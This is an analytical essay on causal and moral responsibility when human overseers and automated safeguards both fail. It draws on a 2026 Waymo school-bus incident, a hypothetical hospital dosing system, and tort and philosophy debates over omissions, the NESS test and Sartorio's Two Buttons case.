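# Responsibility for AI incidents when human overseers and automated monitors both fail

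## What human reviewers and automated controls do, and how both can fail

Companies, hospitals and public bodies that use AI often place two safeguards between the system and the people it could harm. A human reviewer's job is to approve, monitor or stop what the system does. An automated control is meant to detect or stop harm without waiting for a person's decision, and the term includes monitors that only raise an alarm. When the reviewer does nothing or does the wrong thing, and the automated control also fails, who is responsible depends a good deal on how the two safeguards connect.

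On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars passed the bus. The Waymo car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice. After a fourth car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. There was no crash. These facts come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board,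 which investigates transport accidents.

As of early December 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause or issued a later report. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the self-driving safety specialist Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) therefore overstates the investigators' findings. The agent's answer was wrong, but Waymo had also recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 for a software update. Waymo said a software issue had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a school bus and then proceeding, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The NTSB has not reported whether the car in Austin would have remained stopped if the agent had answered "Yes"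 or had not answered at all.

In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update was an adequate remedy. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. Waymo also made a relevant decision further up the company. Koopman notes that the Austin school district had asked it to stop driving during school bus hours, and it refused.

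### What human oversight is

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, the definition excludes lucky catches, such as when a nurse with no oversight role happens to glance at a screen and spots an error, even though such catches are useful.

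*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines oversight more loosely, as any mechanism through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. This includes ordinary users who click through an AI agent's permission requests. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) is stricter. It requires an overseer to be systematically prepared and in a position to notice problems and step in, so that the risk falls substantially. Under this definition, a person who approves everything without thinking is part of the process but does not oversee it. An organisation that wanted to point to its reviewer after an accident would therefore have to show that the reviewer could have made a difference.

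In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system proposes drug orders and a pharmacist reviews them. The system proposes 50 milligrams of a drug for a patient who needs 5.

The hospital might have the pharmacist approve each order before it reaches the ward, which is called having a human "in the loop". Or the orders might go out automatically after ten minutes while the pharmacist watches the list and can cancel any of them, which puts the human "on the loop". The pharmacist might also review last week's log and ask for changes to the AI system, but by then the patient has already had the dose. The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) work this way. They read records of conversations between students and an AI system and give feedback on its answers.

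Review afterwards differs from the other two because the reviewer cannot step in before the decision takes effect. Baum and Laux say explicitly that elapsed time does not matter. A pharmacist who reads a whole day's orders in one batch, before the hospital releases any of them, can still change or stop each one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an AI agent takes an irreversible step and only then asks a person, the person gets a notification and has no control, however quickly the question follows. Some organisations move people even further from individual decisions, leaving them to set objectives and review aggregate performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "over the loop" and says it copes with large volumes, but harm to an individual is noticed late.

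Where the review happens in the process also determines what the reviewer can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its details. If the pharmacist's screen shows "start antibiotic treatment" but leaves out the dose, the pharmacist approves the treatment without checking the dose.

### Wrong approvals and missing vetoes

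On the well-known scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, a level 5 computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and a level 6 computer carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that this is a change of kind, although the scale treats it as one more step towards machine authority. An approval requirement is a gate that stays shut until someone opens it, while a veto window is a switch that someone can use to redirect a process that otherwise runs without them.

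That matters for responsibility because whoever designs the screen decides whether a pharmacist's mistake is an act or an omission, a failure to do something that one could have done or was expected to do. Suppose the pharmacist is distracted and never really looks at the order for 50 milligrams. With an approval screen, the overdose goes out only if the pharmacist presses "approve", which is an act. If the pharmacist does nothing, the patient gets no drug, which may be bad but is not an overdose. With a veto screen, the overdose goes out if the pharmacist does nothing. The mistake is then an omission, even though the lapse of attention and the injury are the same as with the approval screen.

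But the pharmacist who approved the order also failed to read it, and one could reasonably say that this omission was the real mistake and the button press a formality. Habit can also make approval more like an omission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding tool's permission prompts. As Anthropic notes, most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone does not show that people let errors through. But someone who has pressed the same button hundreds of times may be doing almost nothing when they press it again. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue".

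The opposite case is a pharmacist on the veto screen who reads an order, judges it fine and leaves it alone. For Baum and Laux, this careful inaction makes no causal difference to that order, which would have gone out anyway. It still has value, because the pharmacist would have stopped a bad order. If the hospital requires a sign-off before the order can take effect, the pharmacist is acting as a gate again, however routine the signature. An investigator may be unable to tell whether the pharmacist read the order or was away from the screen if the log records only cancelled orders.

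Anthropic's usage data, as described in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, show that experienced users switch from manual to automatic approval and interrupt more often when something looks odd. This shifts their possible mistakes from wrong approvals towards missed interruptions. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default in place of manual approval.

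The agent in Michigan made a mistake by giving a wrong answer, whereas an agent who ignored the prompt would have made one by failing to act. The consequences of that failure would depend on what the car does when it gets no answer.

### Three ways to connect the two safeguards

Now give the hospital an automated control as well. There are three arrangements to keep apart.

In an *either-suffices arrangement*, each safeguard could prevent the harm by itself. For example, a pharmacist can block a harmful drug order, and so can a dose checker, a program that compares every order with the normal range for the drug. In a *both-needed arrangement*, the harm stops only if both safeguards work. For example, once a drug is running through a pump, the pump might stop only if the pharmacist presses "stop" and an automatic valve closes. In an *alert-dependent arrangement*, the reviewer sees only what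 the automated control flags, so the pharmacist never sees an order that the dose checker lets through.

| Arrangement | What prevents the overdose | If the pharmacist alone does the job | If the automated control alone works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either-suffices | The pharmacist or the dose checker blocks the order | No overdose | No overdose |
| Both-needed | The pharmacist presses "stop" and the valve closes | Overdose | Overdose |
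| Alert-dependent | The dose checker flags the order and the pharmacist then blocks it | Overdose, because the order never reaches the pharmacist | Overdose, because the pharmacist dismisses the flag |

Suppose the AI system proposes 100 tenfold overdoses, and the pharmacist and the automated control each fail one time in ten, independently of each other. If either check alone can stop an overdose, about one reaches a patient (100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1). If both must work to stop one, about 19 do: nine where only the pharmacist failed, nine where only the automated control failed, and one where both did.

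The alert-dependent arrangement also lets about 19 orders through, but they divide differently. The dose checker fails to flag ten, and the pharmacist wrongly clears nine of the 90 that it does flag. It is odd to say that both safeguards failed in the ten unflagged cases, because the pharmacist never saw those orders. On average, the pharmacist would have missed one of the ten if shown them all, but nobody can tell which one.

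The pharmacist and the dose checker probably don't fail independently, so together they protect patients less than two independent checks would. If the patient's record contains the wrong weight, both may accept 50 milligrams as reasonable. People also check a machine less once they have found it reliable (automation complacency), so a good dose checker can make the pharmacist less careful. Baum and Laux describe a subtler link, in which a clinician who works for a long time with a warning system in intensive care may adopt the system's way of identifying dangerous patterns and keep using it even when overriding the system.

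The pharmacist can fail at several points, and is not equally at fault for each. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that the information be available and that the reviewer notice it and interpret it correctly. The screen might leave out the patient's weight or show it in a corner where nobody looks. Or the pharmacist might see everything and mistake the dose for an unusual but legitimate treatment. To intervene, the reviewer also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that still works at that moment. A pharmacist who spots the error cannot stop the dose if they have no permission to overrule the prescribing doctor or if the pump has already emptied.

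An automated control can fail in just as many ways. The dose checker may have the wrong limit for this drug, or no entry for it. An alarm may sound in an empty room. A valve may receive the right signal but jam.

From the published facts, the Austin incident looks most like the alert-dependent arrangement, because the reviewer was looking at the bus in response to a question from the car. The alert worked, but the reviewer gave the wrong answer, and the software then did not stop the car from proceeding, although the bus's stop arms were still out.

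### Four senses of "responsible"

Calling someone "responsible" for the overdose can mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sorts these meanings with a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. One meaning covers the duties that come with a role, such as the pharmacist's duty to check doses. Those duties exist before anything goes wrong. Four other meanings apply once something has gone wrong.

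Anything that contributed to the harm is causally responsible for it, whether or not anyone was at fault. The jammed valve is causally responsible for the overdose, although it makes no sense to blame a valve.

According to Porter and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they were a cause of it, had a practical choice, and could foresee the consequences. To deserve blame, they must also have failed in a duty or taken less care than others can expect. These conditions are probably met by a pharmacist who had the order on the screen and time to read it, but probably not by one whom the dose checker never alerted.

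Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. A party can be liable without being to blame. For example, the manufacturer of a defective valve may have to compensate the patient even if nobody at the factory was careless.

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. The hospital's managers may have to explain to a health regulator why one pharmacist was watching 400 orders an hour, whatever a court later decides about the injury. (Porter and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for deserving blame.)

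A company can be held accountable even when nobody is injured. Nobody was hurt on East Oltorf Street, so there is no injured child to compensate, but Waymo still has to answer for its cars to NHTSA, whose investigations can end in a recall. The NTSB has less power because, as Koopman explains, its recommendations are not binding.

Porter and colleagues make causal responsibility a necessary condition of both liability and moral responsibility. A pharmacist who approved an overdose easily meets this condition, but for one who only failed to cancel it, someone must first show that doing nothing can be a cause.

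## When a failure to act counts as a cause

Some causes are easy to recognise because one event leads to another, as when a spark lands on a dry leaf and the leaf burns. But when a pharmacist leaves an order for 50 milligrams unchanged, the order goes out, the pump runs, and the drug enters the patient's blood without any action by the pharmacist.

John Stuart Mill had the same difficulty with a sentry who was away from his post when the enemy surprised the army. Mill wrote that "from a mere negation, no consequences can proceed", in a passage that the American tort scholar Richard Wright quotes in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001). But Mill thought the full cause included negative conditions as well as positive ones, so the sentry's absence was part of why nothing stopped the enemy's advance.

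The legal philosopher Michael Moore goes further and denies that absences can be causes at all. Jonathan Schaffer criticised this view, as Moore recounts in *Four Friendly Critics* (2012). One difficulty for Moore is that ordinary causal chains often include absences. If the drug is an opioid, the overdose stops the patient's breathing, and the patient dies from lack of oxygen. That lack is an absence, so if absences cause nothing, even someone who injected the overdose on purpose did not cause the death. In *Moore on Causation and Responsibility* (2014), Wright argues that every causal chain involving human action includes absences. If so, Moore cannot deny that absences are causes and also hold, as he does, that legal responsibility depends mainly on causation.

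In *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability*, Wright (2022) gives omissions a more limited role, in which an omission usually contributes to a harm by causing the failure of a process that would have prevented it. The pharmacist's inaction does not itself deliver the drug, but it leaves in place an order whose cancellation would have kept the drug out of the vein.

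The law could also treat omissions as a separate ground of responsibility instead of as causes. A court would then ask only whether the pharmacist had a duty to stop the overdose and would have stopped it by doing that duty. But deciding whether the pharmacist would have stopped it raises most of the problems discussed below. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, wants a fuller explanation of why the law should nonetheless count omissions as causes. Stark is responding to Andrew Simester, who accepts that omissions can be causes but holds that one person's failure to prevent a harm cannot relieve someone else of causal responsibility for it. On Simester's view, a hospital whose AI system ordered the overdose could not deny causing it by pointing to the pharmacist's failure to cancel the order.

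### The Queen of England and the unwatered plant

The usual account of omissions as causes is counterfactual: a failure to act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without that failure. If someone promises to water a friend's plant but forgets, and the plant dies, their forgetting was a cause because the plant would have lived if they had watered it.

But the plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio calls this the "Queen of England problem" in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (2004). The case is in effect an either-suffices arrangement in which billions of people were safeguards and all of them failed. By the same reasoning, the causes in the hospital case include the inaction of every nurse who walked past the pump and of the finance director, who could have come downstairs and unplugged it.

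A common reply is that duties or norms determine which omissions count as causes. On this view, the friend's failure to water the plant counts and the Queen's does not, because only the friend had promised to water it. The norm need not be moral, so the reply can also cover a valve that fails to close, since a valve is supposed to close even though it has no duties.

An example in Ann Whittle's *Responsibility in Context* (2017) gives some independent reason to think that causal claims depend on a standard of comparison. A patient needs at least 100 milligrams of a drug to survive and receives exactly 100. That dose caused the patient's survival compared with no drug, but not compared with 200 milligrams, because the patient would have survived on that too. The philosopher Peter Menzies uses what would normally have happened as the comparison. On his view, if the hospital normally gives 200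 milligrams and someone gave 100 by mistake, the smaller dose was not a cause of survival. Whittle concludes that the same causal claim can be true in one context and false in another.

The objection to this reply is that a plant dries out in the same way whether or not anyone promised to water it. Wright insists that causation is a factual matter and should be kept separate from judgements about who behaved badly. The reply may also make the argument circular. Porter and colleagues, for instance, make causing the harm a condition of being to blame for it, but that condition adds little if one has to know who failed in a duty before one can say who caused the harm. "Normal" is also ambiguous. In a hospital where nobody ever looks at the veto screen, ignoring it is normal in the sense of usual, but it still breaks the rules.

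Courts mostly avoid this problem by deciding duty before causation. David Fischer explains in *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases* (1992) that every event has countless causes, most of them innocent, so courts make the injured person identify exactly what was careless and then show that this aspect of the conduct made a difference. Even if the finance director's absence was, strictly speaking, one of the causes of the overdose, a court would have no reason to discuss it, because unplugging pumps was never part of the director's job.

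What the injured person picks out as careless also affects how much they have to prove. Fischer's example is a steam locomotive that has no spark arrester and sets fire to the brush beside the track. If the carelessness lay in running the locomotive at all in such dry weather, the claimant must show that one of its sparks started the fire. If it lay in leaving off the arrester, the claimant must also show that an arrester would have caught that spark, which is easy if arresters stop 99.9% of sparks and much harder if they stop 70%. Similarly, a patient who argues that the hospital should never have let an AI system order this drug has less to prove than one who argues that it should have repaired the dose checker. (Wright thinks Fischer exaggerates the difference between acts and omissions here. Someone who damaged a working arrester would have committed an act, and the court would still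 have to ask whether an undamaged one would have caught the spark.)

### The but-for test in the three arrangements

Under the counterfactual test, which lawyers call the but-for test, a failure is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Applying this test to the overdose means imagining one failure corrected at a time, with everything else unchanged. In each row below, the pharmacist did not stop the overdose and the automated control failed.

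| Arrangement | If the pharmacist had acted | If the automated control had worked | But-for causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either-suffices | No overdose | No overdose | Both failures |
| Both-needed | Overdose, because the valve is stuck | Overdose, because nobody pressed "stop" | Neither failure |
| Alert-dependent | Overdose, because the order never reached the pharmacist | No overdose, if the pharmacist would have acted on the flag | Only the control's failure |

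When either the pharmacist or the dose checker alone could have stopped the order, each failure is a full cause. This often surprises people who expect the blame to be split between them. The pharmacist cannot escape blame by saying that the dose checker should have caught the order, and the checker's supplier cannot use the pharmacist's mistake as an excuse.

The alert-dependent result requires a guess about how the pharmacist would have responded to a flag. A missing flag caused the overdose only if the pharmacist would have heeded it, and some pharmacists dismiss flags. Fischer finds the same difficulty in cases about missing warnings, where the court must decide whether anyone would have read the warning and followed it. In the earlier example, the pharmacist would have missed about one of the ten unflagged overdoses even if the dose checker had flagged them. A court that needs only to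 find causation more likely than not would find that a missing flag caused each of the ten, and would probably be wrong about one.

The hospital's choice of arrangement can also be a but-for cause. If it had shown the pharmacist every order instead of only the flagged ones, the pharmacist would probably have caught most of the ten, assuming the longer list did not make the checking worse. So in the alert-dependent arrangement, even if the pharmacist is not a cause, whoever designed the screen may be.

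In Austin, the agent's "No" was a but-for cause of the Waymo car's passing the bus if the car would not have passed it after a "Yes", but what the car would have done is still unknown.

### When both safeguards were needed and both failed

The awkward row in the table is the both-needed arrangement. Suppose the pharmacist in charge of the pump is reading a magazine and the valve is stuck. If only one of these failures were corrected, the drug would still flow, so neither is a cause under the but-for test.

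The two safeguards will not often fail together if their failures are independent. In the earlier example, both failed in only one of the 19 overdoses that got through, and the but-for test gives a clear answer for the other 18. Anything that makes the pharmacist and the valve fail together, such as a power cut that disables both the screen and the valve, raises the share of overdoses in which both fail.

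The result is still strange. If the valve works, the pharmacist's failure is a cause of the overdose. If the hospital also neglects the valve, neither failure counts as a cause, because correcting either one alone would not have prevented the overdose. Wright, discussing a similar case, considers it clearly wrong to conclude that neither omission was a cause, since the harm would not have happened if both people had done their jobs. But this shows only that there is a cause somewhere among the two failures, not whether it is one of them or both.

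Sartorio contrasts the but-for answer with the answer a regularity theory would give. In its simplest form, a regularity theory counts something as a cause if it was enough, in the circumstances and given the laws of nature, to bring about the effect. The pharmacist's failure and the stuck valve were each enough to keep the pump running, so both are causes on this view.

The NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", is a more careful version of that idea. *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers*, an article by Enno Fischer, gives Wright's 1985 formulation: a condition counts as a cause of a result if and only if it was "a necessary element of a set of antecedent ..." that together were enough to produce the result. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré put forward an earlier version in 1959.

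For the pump, the test works like this:

1. List the conditions that actually held. The pump contained a tenfold dose, it was running, nobody disconnected the line, the pharmacist did not press "stop", and the valve did not close.
2. Take all of them except the stuck valve. These are sufficient for the overdose, because without a press of the button the pump runs on whatever the valve does.
3. Now remove the pharmacist's failure from that set. The remaining conditions leave open that the pharmacist pressed the button and the valve closed, so they no longer guarantee an overdose. The pharmacist's failure was therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, and counts as a cause.
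4. Do the same with the valve, this time leaving the pharmacist's failure out of the set from the start. The stuck valve comes out as a cause too.

The result depends on step 2, which leaves one of the failures out of the set. If the set contained both, removing either would still leave enough for an overdose, so neither would be necessary. This test requires a condition to be necessary to at least one sufficient set, whereas the but-for test requires it to be necessary given everything else that actually happened.

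Enno Fischer gets much the same answer from a causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. In a version adapted to the pump, P is 1 if the pharmacist presses "stop" and V is 1 if the valve closes. The pump stops (S = 1) only if both happen, so S = P ∧ V, where ∧ means "and". The overdose happens (O = 1) if the pump does not stop, so O = ¬S. In the actual case, P and V are both 0, and changing P alone to 1 makes no difference to O. But if V is set to 1, O depends on P, which is enough to make P = 0 a cause under an influential definition that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2005. Under Halpern's 2016 definition, the two failures together are the cause and each is a part of it. Swapping P and V leaves the equations unchanged, so any definition that depends only on the structure of this model must treat the pharmacist and the valve alike.

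Someone who thinks that only one of them was a cause will object that the model treats the two alike from the start. Fischer grants this, but he values the model because the objector then has to say what fact distinguishes them.

Sartorio has a different objection to counting both failures as causes. A surgeon does not operate on a patient whose tumour is too deep for anyone to remove, and the patient dies. The patient would have lived if the surgeon had operated and the tumour had been shallower. If such reasoning makes the pharmacist's failure a cause when the valve was stuck, it seems to make the surgeon's failure a cause too. Sartorio argues that the same reasoning could make any omission a cause of anything that followed it. A defender of NESS can answer that the sufficient set must follow a real causal law and cannot be built from arbitrary "what if" conditions. That may well be right,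 but much then depends on what counts as a real causal law, which the definition alone does not settle. Sartorio proposes that neither individual failure caused the harm, but that the joint failure did, meaning the fact that the two safeguards did not both work.

### The unused brakes

Wright invented the modern form of the NESS test, but he thinks that in many cases of this kind only one of the two failures is a cause. The argument has developed around an example in which a car rental company fails to find and repair defective brakes. The driver, unaware of the defect, never tries to brake and hits a pedestrian. The brakes would have failed if the driver had used them, and working brakes would not have helped a driver who did not use them. The example has the same structure as the pump case, with the rental company in place of whoever maintained the valve.

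The example comes from a real case, *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams*, which the Supreme Court of Alabama decided in 1928. For years scholars said the court found the rental company not liable because its failure had not caused the injury. Wright described the case this way in 2001, alongside similar cases, such as one in which a hotel had no fire escape and a guest died without looking for one. Wright retracted this description in *Rethinking the Saunders braking case* (2025), a message to an academic mailing list. According to Wright, the court held that there was not enough evidence that the brakes were defective, and apparently only the rental company was sued. If that is correct, the court never had to decide which of two proven failures caused the injury, and the famous example is a hypothetical named after the case.

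Wright has also changed his mind about the hypothetical. From 1985 to 2011 he held that the driver's failure, not the company's, was the cause. When a car brakes, the driver presses the pedal, fluid puts pressure on the brake cylinders, and then the pads slow the wheels. Since the driver never pressed the pedal, the process stopped before the condition of the brakes could matter, so the driver's failure pre-empted the defect.

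By 2022 Wright had switched to the rental company. What matters now is the moment at which the process of braking irretrievably failed, and with defective brakes that moment came before the driver's inattention. "You cannot cause the failure of an already failed causal process," Wright writes in the 2025 message. So the company's failure was a cause of the injury and the driver's failure to brake was not. (In the Florida case in which a jury held both Tesla and a driver liable, Wright thinks that neither had made braking impossible before the other failed, so both were causes.)

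Both of Wright's positions give the first failure priority, but "first" used to mean first in the working order of the brakes and now means first in time. In the hospital case, suppose the valve seized on Monday, the overdose ran on Tuesday, and pressing "stop" is what signals the valve to close. On the older view, the pharmacist's failure to press it was the only cause, because the signal never went out. On the newer view, the seized valve was the only cause, because the shutdown was already broken by Tuesday. If the button and the valve operate independently, Wright's older view makes both failures causes. He reached that conclusion in 2001 about an example from Hart and Honoré, in which two people each fail to turn off a switch and a fire breaks out that would have been prevented only if both switches had been turned off.

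The newer rule has some appeal, because it seems that nobody can cause a failure that has already happened, and an investigator with good logs could often apply it. But it is hard to say when a shutdown has failed "irretrievably". If a technician could have freed the valve in ten minutes at any time on Monday night, the shutdown failed irretrievably only when there was no longer time to free the valve, not when the valve seized. That might be just before the pharmacist should have pressed the button, or just after. Whether the pharmacist caused anything would then depend on how quickly a technician could have reached the pump, which is odd.

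Enno Fischer does not think that either answer follows from the comparisons Wright uses. In one, a fielder catches a ball that a second fielder would otherwise have caught before it hit a window. Most people say the first fielder saved the window. If the second fielder is replaced with a solid brick wall, that claim becomes implausible, since the window was never in danger. Fischer argues that defective brakes are more like the wall, because they were certain not to work, so the comparison does not support singling out the driver. It does not support singling out the company either, because nobody would say that the wall saved the window if the fielder caught the ball before it could reach the wall.

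One can write a model in which only the driver's failure is a cause. It must assume that brakes "fail" only when someone tries to use them, so the defective brakes in the story did not fail. Fischer finds this use of the word doubtful. The model must also link the driver's inaction to the collision without going through the brakes, and it is hard to see what that link could be.

Sometimes, though, there is such a link. If the driver could have swerved, the driver could have prevented the accident whatever the state of the brakes, so the driver's inaction is a but-for cause and the company's failure is not. The pharmacist might likewise have been able to phone the ward and have a nurse disconnect the line. In that case the arrangement was never both-needed, even if the pump's manual describes it that way. An investigator should look for such alternatives before debating NESS.

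One failure can also have priority as a cause if it explains the other. Suppose the pump's screen showed "valve fault" and the pharmacist did not press "stop" because it seemed pointless. The stuck valve then explains the pharmacist's inaction too, and a working valve would have prevented the overdose. Enno Fischer discusses a painter who throws a spray can into the rubbish without reading its label, which does not warn that the can may explode in a fire. The can explodes when someone burns the rubbish. Most people who considered the case in an earlier study by David Fischer thought the missing warning had priority, even though an unread warning is no better than a missing one. Enno Fischer suggests that a conspicuous warning might have made the painter look. An alarm that should have sounded is like that warning. If its whole purpose was to end the pharmacist's inattention, that inattention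 is not an independent failure.

### Settling the matter by policy

David Fischer doubts that a purely factual test can resolve cases in which each of two omissions was enough for the harm. Courts have generally handled easier cases well, such as two fires that merge and burn down a house. It is harder when a manufacturer leaves an instruction off a label that the user would not have read anyway. Fischer says such cases arise very often, courts frequently fail to notice what is special about them, and courts can decide them satisfactorily only on policy grounds.

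Jane Stapleton, another tort scholar, extends this to overdetermined harms generally, according to Wright, who disagrees with her. A harm is overdetermined when two or more failures occur and each is enough for the harm, so removing one changes nothing. Stapleton argues that once everyone agrees on the facts, a dispute over what "caused" such a harm is really about who should answer for it. For example, a traveller's first enemy poisons his water, a second empties the barrel, and he dies of thirst. Lawyers who agree on these facts still disagree about what caused his death. Stapleton also argues against letting both wrongdoers go, because it would bring the law into disrepute if a person injured by two careless parties recovered nothing when a person injured by one recovers in full.

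The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of US tort law, reaches a similar result through its rule for multiple sufficient causes. If each of several acts would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time in the absence of the others, each counts as a factual cause. The rule would cover the pump case if it were applied to omissions. The pharmacist's failure to press the button would have been a but-for cause if the valve had worked, and the stuck valve would have been one if the pharmacist had pressed the button, so both would count as factual causes.

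Wright replies that Stapleton and Fischer confuse what happened with who should pay. If one fire destroys a house and another arrives hours later, the second fire did not burn the house down, however careless the person who lit it. In the traveller's case, nobody drank the poison, so it did not kill him. These examples are good, but they are easy partly because something visibly happened first. In the pump case, two things did not happen, and Wright has given opposite answers about the brakes on the same facts. That is some evidence for Fischer's view that the facts do not settle the question of causation in double-omission cases.

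Wright does leave room for fairness at a later stage, through what he calls the "no worse off" limit. A defendant who wrongfully caused harm does not have to pay damages if the harm would have occurred even if nobody had acted wrongfully. If the valve stuck because the hospital skipped its maintenance, the limit does not help a pharmacist whose failure was a cause. If it stuck because of a flaw that no reasonable inspection would have found, the patient would have received the overdose even if everybody had behaved properly, so the pharmacist owes no damages for it. Wright says that courts often apply this limit while mistaking it for the but-for test. A draft of the Restatement's volume on remedies rejected the limit, and Wright criticised the draft for this in 2022.

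## Is a careless reviewer responsible if the machine would have failed anyway?

In the pump case, the pharmacist was reading a magazine, but the valve was stuck, so pressing "stop" would not have saved the patient from the overdose. It therefore seems harsh to hold the pharmacist responsible for the injury. But the stuck valve also seems too easy an excuse, since the pharmacist didn't know about it and would have kept reading even if the valve had worked.

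Porter and colleagues, like many philosophers, hold that people are morally responsible only for outcomes they caused. If so, whether the pharmacist is responsible depends on how the dispute about causes in the previous section is resolved. Sartorio argued in 2004, however, that a person can be responsible for an outcome without having caused it.

### Two Buttons and Two Buttons-One Stuck

In *Two Buttons*, a dangerous chemical has leaked at a plant and will explode unless buttons A and B are pressed at the same moment, which seals the room. Two workers, Ada and Ben, sit in separate rooms, each by one of the buttons. Their job is to prevent accidents, and both know what to do, but they have no time to contact each other. Each independently decides to go on reading a magazine, and the chemical explodes.

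In *Two Buttons-One Stuck*, Ada behaves exactly the same way, but an automatic mechanism replaces Ben. It is set to press button B, and the button jams.

Ada could not have prevented the explosion in either case by pressing her button. Sartorio nevertheless thinks that she is responsible for it in Two Buttons and not in Two Buttons-One Stuck. The argument has six steps:

1. Ada is responsible for the explosion in Two Buttons.
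2. Ada's failure to press button A did not cause the explosion in Two Buttons-One Stuck.
3. If her failure did not cause the explosion in Two Buttons-One Stuck, it did not cause it in Two Buttons either.
4. So her failure did not cause the explosion in Two Buttons (from 2 and 3).
5. Nothing else that Ada did or failed to do caused the explosion in Two Buttons.
6. So a person can be responsible for an outcome without causing it (from 1, 4 and 5).

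Sartorio considers step 5 obvious. Ada also failed to cast a magic spell that would have prevented the explosion, but everyone else failed to do this too, so this failure could not explain why Ada in particular is responsible. Premises 1, 2 and 3 are more controversial.

### Can two careless people excuse each other?

Premise 1 is that Ada is responsible when Ben fails too. If Ben's misconduct excused Ada, hers would equally excuse him, and nobody would be responsible for an explosion that happened only because both neglected their jobs. Sartorio finds this unacceptable. She thinks Ada and Ben share responsibility, as the members of a gang do for a robbery, though she does not say how much each should bear. She also cites Tony Honoré's example of two building contractors who independently fail to deliver essential supplies on time. Honoré thought each was clearly responsible for the delay.

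Moore holds that when each of two omissions is enough to let a harm happen, neither person is morally responsible for it. Sartorio's reply, *Two Wrongs Do Not Make a Right* (2012), traces this to Moore's view that actions can be causes and omissions cannot. On that view, two people who each fire a fatal shot at the same victim can both be responsible for the death, but two people who each fail to press a button cannot both be responsible for the explosion. If omissions cause nothing, Ada could be linked to the explosion only if pressing the button would have prevented it. It would have happened anyway, because Ben would still have been reading his magazine.

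Moore's position is consistent, and he can still say that Ada and Ben both behaved badly. But it oddly implies that Ben's neglect frees Ada from responsibility for the explosion, even though his neglect is also relevant to it. If Ben had pressed his button, the explosion would have depended on Ada alone, and she could have been responsible for it. This strongly supports premise 1, though there is no neutral way to settle the matter. Moore describes part of his exchange with Sartorio as trading intuitions.

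### Sharks, umbrellas and too many causes

Premise 2 is that Ada's failure did not cause the explosion when button B jammed. Someone who uses the NESS test will deny this, since that test can count both Ada's failure and the jam as causes.

Sartorio replies, as with the surgeon and the inoperable tumour, that this would count far too many things as causes, including failures to act when some obstacle would have made the action useless.

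The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza described such an obstacle in 1998, in an example called *Sharks*. John sees a drowning child he believes he could easily save, but he decides not to bother. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have killed him before he reached the child. If Ada's failure was a cause, John's seems to have been one too, because he would have saved the child if he had jumped in and there had been no sharks. Sartorio adds a concrete wall, strong currents and explosives to the water. By the same reasoning, John's staying on the beach would still be a cause of the death.

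In a stranger example, Sartorio goes to work in Wisconsin without an umbrella, and a friend's plant dies in Argentina. Carrying an umbrella would have saved the plant if a man called Larry had been disposed to fly there and water it if she carried one. Larry had no such disposition, but by the reasoning applied to the jammed button, his lack of it is only another obstacle, so leaving the umbrella at home caused the plant to die. This is worse than the Queen of England problem, because the Queen's omission at least involved the plant.

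The earlier defence of the NESS test, that causes must follow real causal laws, deals with Larry and the umbrella, but the sharks are harder to set aside because swimming out and not being eaten on the way are both ordinary parts of a rescue at sea. So anyone who counts Ada as a cause has a reason to count John as one too, which many people will find hard to believe. But if they accept it, Sartorio has not shown that someone can be responsible for an outcome without causing it. On this view, Ada caused the explosion in both cases, and they still have to explain why the jam should affect her responsibility.

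### Does it matter that a person was at the other button?

Sartorio supports premise 3 with an example of two rocks that hit a window at the same time and shatter it. To find out whether one person's throw was a cause, nobody would ask whether another person or an automatic catapult threw the second rock. Similarly, what Ada caused should not depend on who or what failed to press button B. Her failure is a cause in both cases under the simplest regularity theory and in neither under the simplest counterfactual theory.

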